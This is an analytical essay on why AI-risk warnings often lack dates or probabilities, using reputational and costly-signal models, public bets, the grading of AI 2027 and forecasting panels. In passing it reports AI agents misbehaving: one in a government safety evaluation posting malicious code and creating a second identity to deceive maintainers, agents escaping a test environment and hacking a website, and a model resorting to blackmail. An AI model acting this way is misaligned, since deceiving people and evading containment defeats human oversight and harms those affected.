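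These examples show that the date is hard to predict, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose them, and in all of them progress came faster than forecasters expected. That would be a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but it wouldn't justify giving no probabilities. They also compare themselves with the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped write a 1939 letter warning the US government about nuclear weapons and could not have known that the first test was six years away. But the letter did separate its claims by likelihood, describing a nuclear chain reaction in the immediate future as almost certain and powerful new bombs as conceivable but much less certain.

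Their claim that nobody can know when a catastrophe would come is an old one. In 2021, Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that people are very bad at predicting more than two or three years ahead. Holding this view for years is consistent with real ignorance, but a policy that happens to protect a reputation could last just as long. The claim can be tested, but evidence for it would not explain why they give no probabilities.

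### How much protection vagueness provides

Leaving out a date protects some forecasters much more than others. Suppose a listener starts out undecided between a warning and a rival forecast that puts the risk at 1%, and the period in question passes without a catastrophe.

| Risk according to the warning | Listener's confidence in the warning afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 95% | 5% |

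A decade without catastrophe would therefore barely damage Hubinger's reputation if listeners took his estimate to be close to 10%. Christiano risks more by giving roughly even odds, at least if development continues at full speed. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe have the most to gain from leaving out a date, so the third premise is most plausible for Yudkowsky and Soares.

But their forecast can be refuted in a different way. If someone builds superintelligence and humanity survives, the claim in the book's title is false. None of the other speakers named a single observation that would refute them so completely. The remaining ambiguity is in the word "it". After a harmless launch, the authors could say that the new system was not superintelligent, much as the researchers Frankenhuis and colleagues describe narrow an ambiguous term to fit their results. Agreeing on a definition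 in advance would prevent this.

Vagueness can also damage a reputation. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked an earlier resignation letter by Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, as "extreme vagueposting". Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", though it thought members of Congress should know about them. Forlini's (2026) *Fortune* commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, calls Coxon's post vague and without proof. It quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who pointed out that he had revealed no specific wrongdoing.

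These critics mostly want something other than a precise forecast. Forlini asks for emails, examples, names and proposals for legislation. Coxon could have supplied all of them without changing his forecast, and an exact probability might still have disappointed her. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* finds his argument more specific than the summaries suggest: researchers see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Other employees can confirm or deny this claim about incentives inside companies.

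Forlini also suggests that Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove everything first. If so, vagueness could increase the number of warnings even if no one uses it to avoid having their claims checked.

### Whether audiences discount vague warnings

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) notes that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, so neither new content nor better credentials explains the post's reach. Forlini suggests that listeners were more receptive because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. A rational audience might well take a warning more seriously after an event like that.

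The number of views does not show how many people believed the warning, let alone whether they came to think of Coxon as a skilled forecaster. Some listeners do remember failed predictions. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. But Newport does not name the engineer, so the failed prediction counts against people who give such warnings in general and does very little damage to the engineer's own reputation.

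Nobody seems to have tested the fourth premise directly on AI warnings. Researchers could show one group a dated warning and another group the same warning undated, and ask both how skilled the speaker seems. They could then tell both groups that no catastrophe had occurred by that date and ask again. The premise would gain support if the speaker who gave no date kept a better reputation than the evidence justified.

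### The dispute over falsifiability

The book's best-known critics object less to the missing date than to the lack of predictions about earlier events. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that a theory about AI training methods should predict something about the systems that already exist. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Their stake is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

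Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods produce AI systems with preferences alien to ours, and that a powerful system would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Their evidence includes an AI model that resorted to blackmail and another that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings, so they better fit a theory that AI systems have human-like motives. They add that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies is trying to poison the office, when many motives could explain the cookies and nobody has specific evidence of a sinister one.

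This criticism is in some tension with itself, because if the good behaviour of today's AI systems counts against the theory, the theory is testable to some extent. Suppose today's systems had a 60% chance of mostly behaving well if the book's theory is true, and a 90% chance if the rival theory is true. Seeing them behave well should then lower an undecided reader's confidence in the book's theory from 50% to 40%. If the chance is the same under both theories, as Yudkowsky and Soares's answer implies, the observation shouldn't change anyone's mind.

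Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and take this as evidence that developers can make more powerful systems safe by repeated testing and correction. But if both theories predict well-behaved early systems, this history isn't evidence for either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to come when AI first becomes powerful enough to defeat any attempt to correct it. Their critics think that AI will pass through many intermediate stages in which people can still find and fix problems. The disagreement is therefore about whether there will be a sudden step, and evidence from systems of intermediate power would bear on it.

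A reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where others replied to Barnett and colleagues. One argued that the case for AI risk has to rest on logic, because some dangerous behaviour will not appear, or will be easy to counter, until systems are very capable. This reader also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in experiments, people dismiss it as artificial. Another called the "alien preferences" argument a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. The first reader explains why a lack of evidence today should not reassure anyone much, but also concedes that present systems can test the theory only weakly, which is most of what the critics claim.

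*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a newer case, which Christiano described in Toronto. In a UK government safety evaluation, an AI agent posted malicious code on a public site, then created a second identity to persuade the human maintainers that the code was acceptable. This is much closer to what the book warns about than a rude chatbot is, but people also create false identities to get their way, so the case does not settle whether the agent's motives are alien.

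The book's conclusion depends on several such disputes. Lawfare identifies three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Someone who was 90% sure of the pessimistic answer to each of the first two would put the risk from superintelligence at about 81%. If the authors gave separate probabilities for these questions, readers could see how they reached near-certainty, even without a date.

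Barnett and colleagues do not claim to know why the book's predictions are hard to test. They write that the result is the same whether its authors reinterpreted their past claims or had always made vague ones. That restraint is sensible, because someone may offer a hard-to-test theory to protect a reputation or out of sincere belief about something nobody has yet seen.

### Other explanations for vague warnings

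The simplest alternative to the reputational explanation is that Yudkowsky and Soares really don't know when a catastrophe would happen. This would be more likely if they gave equally wide ranges in private, or were just as unwilling to say when welcome developments, such as new cures, will arrive. The reputational explanation would be more likely if their private estimates were much narrower than their public ones.

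A different explanation for the 2023 statement's lack of detail is that many people had to agree on it. If 90% of the potential signatories would have accepted each of a particular date, probability and mechanism, and these opinions were independent, a text with all three would have kept only 73% of them. At 50% each, it would have kept an eighth. Hinton signed the undated statement but has given a dated probability on his own, which suggests that the statement's format kept the details out. Early drafts would be better evidence. If the organisers dropped a figure because signatories disagreed about it, that would favour compromise as the explanation. If they dropped a figure that everybody accepted, it would become more plausible that they wanted to avoid a later check.

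Some speakers also want to change what people do. Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to consider calling for different conditions, and Christiano wants the companies to fix their security before they improve their algorithms further. Axios reports that critics accuse the companies of exaggerating AI's power in order to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Hubinger's statement fits simple campaigning less well. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, but he added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, as NDTV reported. A campaigner would have had less reason to include that reassurance, although it also protects the products of Hubinger's employer.

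An advocate has reason to become more specific when lawmakers ask what to do, since a general warning gives them little to act on. But an expert who fears being wrong has reason to become less specific when someone starts checking forecasts against outcomes.

Finally, a speaker may hope that the warning will prevent what it describes. Christiano's 50/50 forecast assumes that development continues as fast as possible, and he said he hoped the true risk was lower because governments would step in. If they do, that condition won't be met, and the forecast will legitimately go untested. He stated the condition at the start; it would have looked like an excuse if he had added it after three years without a catastrophe.

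A speaker in this position can still let the audience check part of the reasoning by giving the risk both with and without intervention. Suppose that someone puts the one-year risk at 20% without a slowdown, 5% with one and 10% overall. These figures imply that the speaker expects a slowdown with a probability of two thirds, because

⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 20% = 10%.

The audience can check whether the slowdown happens even if it never learns what would have happened without one. A wish to prevent catastrophe would explain the warning more convincingly than concern for reputation if the speaker said in advance which policies would lower the risk and by how much, and then lowered the forecast when governments adopted them.

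### Open-ended reassurance

The reassurance "not any time soon" is at least as vague as most of the warnings, because it gives no deadline or probability and often does not say what will not happen. People who offer it may care about their reputations, know more than they say and expect a forgiving audience, so the same four premises could apply to them.

The models fit reassurance better than they fit alarm. At a 10% prior, the experts in the yes-or-no example say "no" whatever their evidence, so an audience learns nothing from their reassurance, however many of them give it. With a prior that low, most of those who say "no" would be sincere, so the result does not show that any particular person is hiding their evidence.

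The vague word "soon" also protects them in a way that an exact forecast would not. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. People still quote that article because its claim was so exact, but hardly anyone would remember "not any time soon". A famous mistake like this is weak evidence of how often reassurances fail, since nobody collects the ones that turned out to be right.

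Barnett and colleagues expect a period in which people will be able to "observe problems, iterate, and course-correct", but they too give no date by which this should have worked, and no level of AI power at which a failure would refute them. Their claim still meets their own standard better than the warnings do, because it makes a prediction about systems that already exist, namely that each generation should be easier to control than the last. It would be easier to test if they also said what kind of failure in an intermediate system would change their minds.

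Hubinger's reassurance about present models is vague in a different way. "Low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and the statement applies only until the company releases its next model. A number and a date would make such a reassurance clearer, but one safe period would do little to confirm it. Somebody who now says "not any time soon" might instead put the risk of extinction by 2036 at 1%. If the decade then passed safely, a listener who had started out undecided between 1% and 10% would be only 52% confident that the lower figure was right.

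## What committing to a precise forecast would signal

A forecaster who says "a 1% risk by 2036" instead of "not any time soon" gives listeners something to check. Listeners can also learn about the forecaster's skill from that choice, but only if skilled and unskilled forecasters differ in how willing they are to make such a precise forecast.

Economists call a commitment that reveals ability a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, a degree teaches nothing that employers need, but less able people find it so much harder to earn that the higher wage it brings isn't worth the effort. Employers can therefore infer ability from the degree. They couldn't if everyone found it equally hard to earn, no matter how hard it was.

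Being wrong damages a forecaster's reputation, and unskilled forecasters are wrong more often. But they can choose forecasts that are unlikely to fail, as the expert in the urn example did by naming a random colour. They can also collect their rewards before anyone finds out whether they were right.

### Naming the date

This example is original, though its set-up is borrowed from Backus and Little. Everyone agrees that some event is coming, and the question is when. Half of all experts are skilled. The date is knowable on 40% of such questions, and in those cases only skilled experts know it. An expert who names a date without knowing it has a 30% chance of being right. Experts know whether they are skilled, and their reward is proportional to their reputation. They can either name a date or give an undated forecast.

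Of 100 experts, 20 know the date, 30 are skilled but face a question that nobody can answer yet, and 50 are unskilled. Suppose that only the 20 who know the date name one, and that all of the reward comes after that date. An undated forecast then carries a reputation of 30/80, or 0.375. A correct date raises an expert's reputation to 1, and a wrong one lowers it to 0, because no skilled expert would have named it. An unskilled expert compares

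Name a date: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30

Stay undated: 0.375

and stays undated. So do the 30 skilled experts who have no answer. An expert who knows the date can expect 1 from naming it, so naming a date reveals skill. Staying undated does not reveal a lack of skill, because three in eight undated forecasts come from skilled experts.

If s is the share of skilled experts, k the share of questions with a knowable date and r the chance of a lucky guess, guessers stay undated as long as

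r ≤ s(1 − k)/(1 − sk).

A narrow window keeps r low and deters guessers, because "in the first half of 2028" is harder to hit by luck than "around the end of the decade". The formula implies that separating skilled from unskilled experts is harder when more dates are knowable. If k were 60%, an undated forecast would be worth only 0.29, and some unskilled experts would start to guess.

The example works only if the audience treats a wrong date as proof of incompetence. Backus and Little's more forgiving audience would treat a wrong date like an admission of ignorance, so either one would leave a forecaster with a reputation of 0.375. Guessing would then give an expected reputation of 0.56, so every forecaster without an answer would name a date.

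### Rewards that arrive before the date

Forecasters receive attention, invitations and jobs long before anyone can check a distant date. Let e be the share of the reward that depends on reputation before the date. If only skilled experts name dates, the audience gives anyone who does so a reputation of 1 at once. An unskilled expert can then expect

e × 1 + (1 − e) × 0.30 = 0.30 + 0.70e

from guessing, and still 0.375 from staying undated. Guessing is better once e exceeds 0.075/0.70, or about 11%.

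Above that level, some unskilled experts name dates and the audience allows for it. If u is the share of unskilled experts who do so, the reputations are

dated, before the date: D = 0.4/(0.4 + u)

dated and right: C = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3u)

undated: U = 0.6/(1.6 − u)

and unskilled experts must be indifferent between guessing and staying undated:

eD + (1 − e) × 0.3C = U.

When half of the reward comes early, this gives a u of about 24%, so 12 unskilled experts name dates alongside the 20 skilled experts who know them. Skilled experts who don't know the date are also indifferent between naming one and staying vague, and the example assumes that they stay vague.

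| Share of reward that comes before the date | Unskilled experts who name a date | Reputation of a dated forecast at first | Once it proves right | Reputation of an undated forecast | Dated forecasts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 11% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 100% |
| 25% | 11% | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 85% |
| 50% | 24% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 74% |
| 100% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 65% |

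In the last row, naming a date doesn't improve an expert's reputation before that date arrives, because as many unskilled experts as skilled ones name dates. Dated forecasts are still right more than twice as often as guesses, so they are useful to anyone who has to plan.

In Smirnov and Starkov's model, making a prediction initially lowers a forecaster's reputation, whereas here it raises it, because the two models reward reputation differently. In theirs, rewards rise so steeply at the highest reputations that guessers would risk a prediction even if it hurt their reputation at first. Here, rewards are proportional to reputation, so guessers would take that risk only if predicting immediately improved their reputation.

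On this reasoning, a forecast for next year is a stronger signal than an equally precise one for 2060, because someone who names 2060 will have received most of the rewards by then. Christiano risks more with his three-year figure than Hubinger does with his ten-year one, both because it comes due sooner and because it is higher.

### When nobody is left to reward a correct forecast

Now suppose that the event is human extinction and all of the reward comes after the date. An expert who knows the date previously gained 0.625 by naming it, but now gains nothing, because they will receive no reward after the date whether they named it or not. A guesser does worse by naming a date than by giving none, because a correct guess also earns nothing and survivors will remember a wrong one.

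If a share e of the reward comes early, an expert who knows the date can still gain by naming it, but so can a guesser. Suppose the world survives whenever a guess is wrong. Guessing is then worth e, and staying undated is worth 0.375e + 0.70 × 0.375(1 − e). Guessers start naming dates once e exceeds about 30%, compared with 11% earlier, because a lucky guess no longer earns the later reward. A date for extinction could therefore be informative in theory. But the audience could never confirm it, because while anyone is alive to check, the public record of extinction dates can contain only failed forecasts and forecasts that are not yet due.

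A forecaster who wants to show skill therefore has to commit to forecasts of earlier events that people will live to observe, such as AI automating research or causing very fast economic growth. Such an event helps settle the argument about extinction only if the two sides forecast it differently. If two people put the extinction risk at 20% and 0.1% but both correctly predict that AI will automate research by 2030, this would show that both can forecast AI progress, but not whose extinction estimate is better.

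### What different commitments cost, and whom

| Commitment | Who pays most for it | Who can make it cheaply without knowing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Dated probabilities | People who overstate their confidence | People who copy the consensus figure |
| Bets | People who are wrong and can't afford to lose | Rich people, and people who want a loan |
| Stated conditions for changing one's mind | People who meant to reinterpret the evidence later | People who choose conditions that will never arise |
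| A series of short-range forecasts | People with no skill | People who choose easy questions |

Forecasters who bluff when giving dated probabilities can expect only a small penalty. Suppose an unskilled forecaster privately thinks an event is 60% likely. Forecasting 60% gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better, and forecasting 90% gives 0.33. A skilled forecaster whose evidence justifies 90% can expect 0.09. Bluffing therefore worsens the unskilled forecaster's expected score by only 0.09 per forecast, and a single outcome often won't reveal the difference.

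A long series of forecasts can show that a forecaster is skilled. Suppose that skilled forecasters are right 80% of the time and unskilled ones 60%, and that someone gets exactly 80% right. If their reputation, meaning the probability that they are skilled, starts at 0.50, it rises to 0.71 after 10 forecasts, 0.86 after 20 and 0.99 after 50. This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts about AI seldom are, since one burst of progress can decide a dozen of them.

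The annual State of AI Report has kept such a series since 2018. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. A 48% success rate would be impressive for long shots but poor for near-certainties, so readers can infer little about skill from it unless they know how likely each prediction seemed at the time.

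Stating the conditions for changing one's mind works differently, because it commits a forecaster to a way of reading evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

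An audience can check whether such conditions are coherent. Suppose someone whose estimate is 20% says that a particular event would raise it to 30%, and gives the event a 40% chance. If the event does not happen, they must lower their estimate to about 13%, because 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 13.3% = 20%. If they would not lower it, they don't believe at least one of the numbers they gave. Olszewski and Sandroni's results support this kind of test because it uses predictions for circumstances that have not yet arisen.

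### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid the pessimist in advance. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports a later bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same terms.

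The stakes in Yudkowsky's bet are much less informative than the even odds they resemble, because doubling money over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have earned 3%, he would break even at a 27% risk of the world ending. If he could have earned 5.5%, he would break even at no risk at all, and the bet would be an ordinary loan. That return is also why an optimist might like the bet as an investment.

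Paying first also moves the risk of default to the optimist. Colbourn, who has offered to bet up to $250,000, found it hard to guarantee that he would pay and considered putting up a house as collateral. The payment is also an early reward like the one in the date-naming example, so a pessimist with no knowledge receives it on the same day as one who knows the date. This hardly matters at $100 or $250, but larger stakes would attract people who need cash.

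Betting on growth avoids the collection problem, because both sides expect to be around if growth is fast. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes a rebound from a slump.

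At those odds, each side breaks even if the chance is 20%. But MacAskill's side would collect in a world where many people had become much richer and an extra dollar mattered less, so its members probably put the chance above 20%. For the same reason, losing would hurt Moll and Ho less than the size of their stake suggests.

Writing down terms also forces people to find out what they disagree about. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan first describes the disagreement loosely, then dismisses that description as "vague poetry". Under the terms that follow, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges it plausible that one of several events, such as a fourfold rise in world output, has happened by the end of 2044. Making Caplan the judge would be foolish if only the money were at stake, but he is proud of his public betting record, and cheating would damage it.

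None of these bets has come due. So far, a few people on each side have been willing to risk some money, which is evidence that they believe their forecasts but not that they forecast well.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' later forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors made a more demanding commitment in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) says that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and instead offers a scenario with dates and many figures. In that scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

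*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what happened. The last row of the table comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
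| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75% by July. Todd puts the pace at 70 to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, because nearly everyone else expected slower progress than occurred.

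People who grade themselves can choose a flattering method, but these forecasters seem to have chosen a less flattering one. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February, but they reported the lower figure, from averaging over categories, as the better guide. They also disclosed an error in one of their graphs. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve they had meant to publish, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one they did publish. A vaguer claim that AI would soon handle longer tasks could not have contained such a mistake.

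The date in the title also misled readers, who took 2027 as the prediction. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median date was later because of a long tail of later possibilities. A note on the scenario explained the difference in November 2025, and in January 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a further clarification subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

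Their forecasts have since moved towards the year in the title. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models were doing longer tasks than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to become able during 2027 to replace a leading company's whole research staff, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

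The main reason was an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI systems' abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They acknowledged that the model had been wrong and listed possible reasons.

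A rival who had given that outcome a 20% chance would deserve at least five times as much credit for it. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, so it is also uncertain how far off the forecast was.

Frequent revisions can make forecasters look better than they are, since anyone who updates every quarter will be close to the truth just before the event. Scoring each version from the day it appeared corrects for this, and it is possible here because the old forecasts are still online with their dates. The revisions also count slightly in the forecasters' favour, because in Deb and colleagues' model a forecaster who wants to look skilled repeats the first prediction. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved theirs in both directions and explained why.

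This track record covers forecasts of what AI can do and how fast the industry grows. The scenario has two endings, one where developers slow down and one where they race, and nothing so far is evidence of how dangerous superintelligence would be.

### Ren and Khoja's list

Richard Ren and Adam Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction gave no date or probability. Their own list, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025), has more than 30 of each. They set out the rules for deciding each question and ask readers who disagree to do so "legibly so they can be compared later".

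Two of the earliest forecasts have come true. Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% by May. They also gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of the same model and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The best model had therefore evidently passed eight hours more than ten months before the deadline.

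How much credit Ren and Khoja deserve depends on whom they are compared with. A listener who began undecided should now be 68% confident that they are better forecasters than someone who gave each event a 60% chance, and 95% confident that they are better than someone who gave each a 20% chance. The 95% falls to about 81% if the two events could only happen together. One model did achieve both, so the events may have been linked.

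Another forecast shows that a question can have a date, a probability and written rules and still end in an argument. Ren and Khoja gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events. On November 19, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Twelve days later, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots, though the margin was well within the range of chance. Four of the professionals also outscored every individual bot.

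A tie with professionals might be enough to show that AI outperforms "most trained humans", a much larger and weaker group. It would not meet Ren and Khoja's stricter alternative test, which requires AI to outperform expert forecasters. Someone who wanted to protect their reputation could choose whichever reading suited them. Ren and Khoja could have prevented this by naming a judge in advance, as they did for some of their questions about mathematics.

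Ren and Khoja's long-range figures are probably less precise than they look, and may mean little more than "likely". Of their 12 forecasts for 2035 or later, ten have a probability of 70, 75 or 80%, even though the subjects are as different as ageing, the weather and conversation with dolphins. Ren and Khoja may have picked events that they thought would probably happen. But a listener should not conclude that they can tell a 70% chance of perfect 30-day weather models from an 80% chance of a solution to climate change.

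Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so in the last question on the list Ren and Khoja ask whether historians in 2060 will agree that, between 2025 and 2055, humanity faced a risk above 33% of an event that would kill more than 95% of people. They give this an 80% chance. Survivors can answer the question, and the consensus of AI systems also counts if they have become the accepted historians. If Ren and Khoja trust the historians' judgement, their answer implies that they put the risk of such an event at 26% or more.

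But survivors may misjudge a danger they escaped, just as people who have driven home drunk tend to think it was safer than it was. The outcome also won't be known until 2060, 34 years from now. Because so much of the reward comes before then, this forecast is a weak signal of skill, much weaker than the forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

### Forecasting panels

Panels ask many people at once for the probability that something will happen by a given date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, about threats to humanity. By the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

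The superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks, while domain experts gave it 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

The institute also compared people's accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100, and found no significant correlation. This is a serious problem for using earlier events to judge who is right about extinction. The problem may lessen as more questions resolve in 2030, since only a handful of the 38 so far were about AI, and many had the predictable answer that nothing much happened.

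The institute surveys its newer panel repeatedly, so errors become visible sooner. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. Experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

A survey about 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, had more mixed results. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half. If they had predicted only that AI would "advance rapidly", readers could not have seen that they were too optimistic about one measure and too pessimistic about the other.

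Panels are better at exposing a group's errors than an individual's skill. The published figures are mostly medians, so a bad guess does little harm to a participant's reputation. Todd gave up that protection by publishing the forecasts he made for the newer panel. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also says he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow.

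### The cost of false precision

A number can mislead people about what a forecaster believes. The newer panel's experts give a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defines as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Someone who held exactly those views would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The middle half of the range runs from 2039 to 2065, so the headline "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out both the condition and 26 years of uncertainty.

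The wording of a question can cause the same trouble. One question asked this panel what share of its members would later say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched events. An early report by the Forecasting Research Institute treated the answers as probabilities, but a forecaster who is 95% sure that most of the panel will choose "slow" may expect only 60% of its members to do so. The institute corrected the report after readers noticed the problem.

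Demanding a date from everyone would also make dated forecasts less reliable, as the date-naming example shows. If all 100 experts had to name a date, the 20 who know it would be right, and so would 24 of the 80 who guess. Dated forecasts would then be right 44% of the time, instead of always. A correct date would raise an expert's reputation to only 0.66 rather than 1, because 15 of the 44 experts who got it right would be unskilled. Of the 56 who got it wrong, 21 would be skilled experts who knew that nobody could answer the question but had no way to say so.
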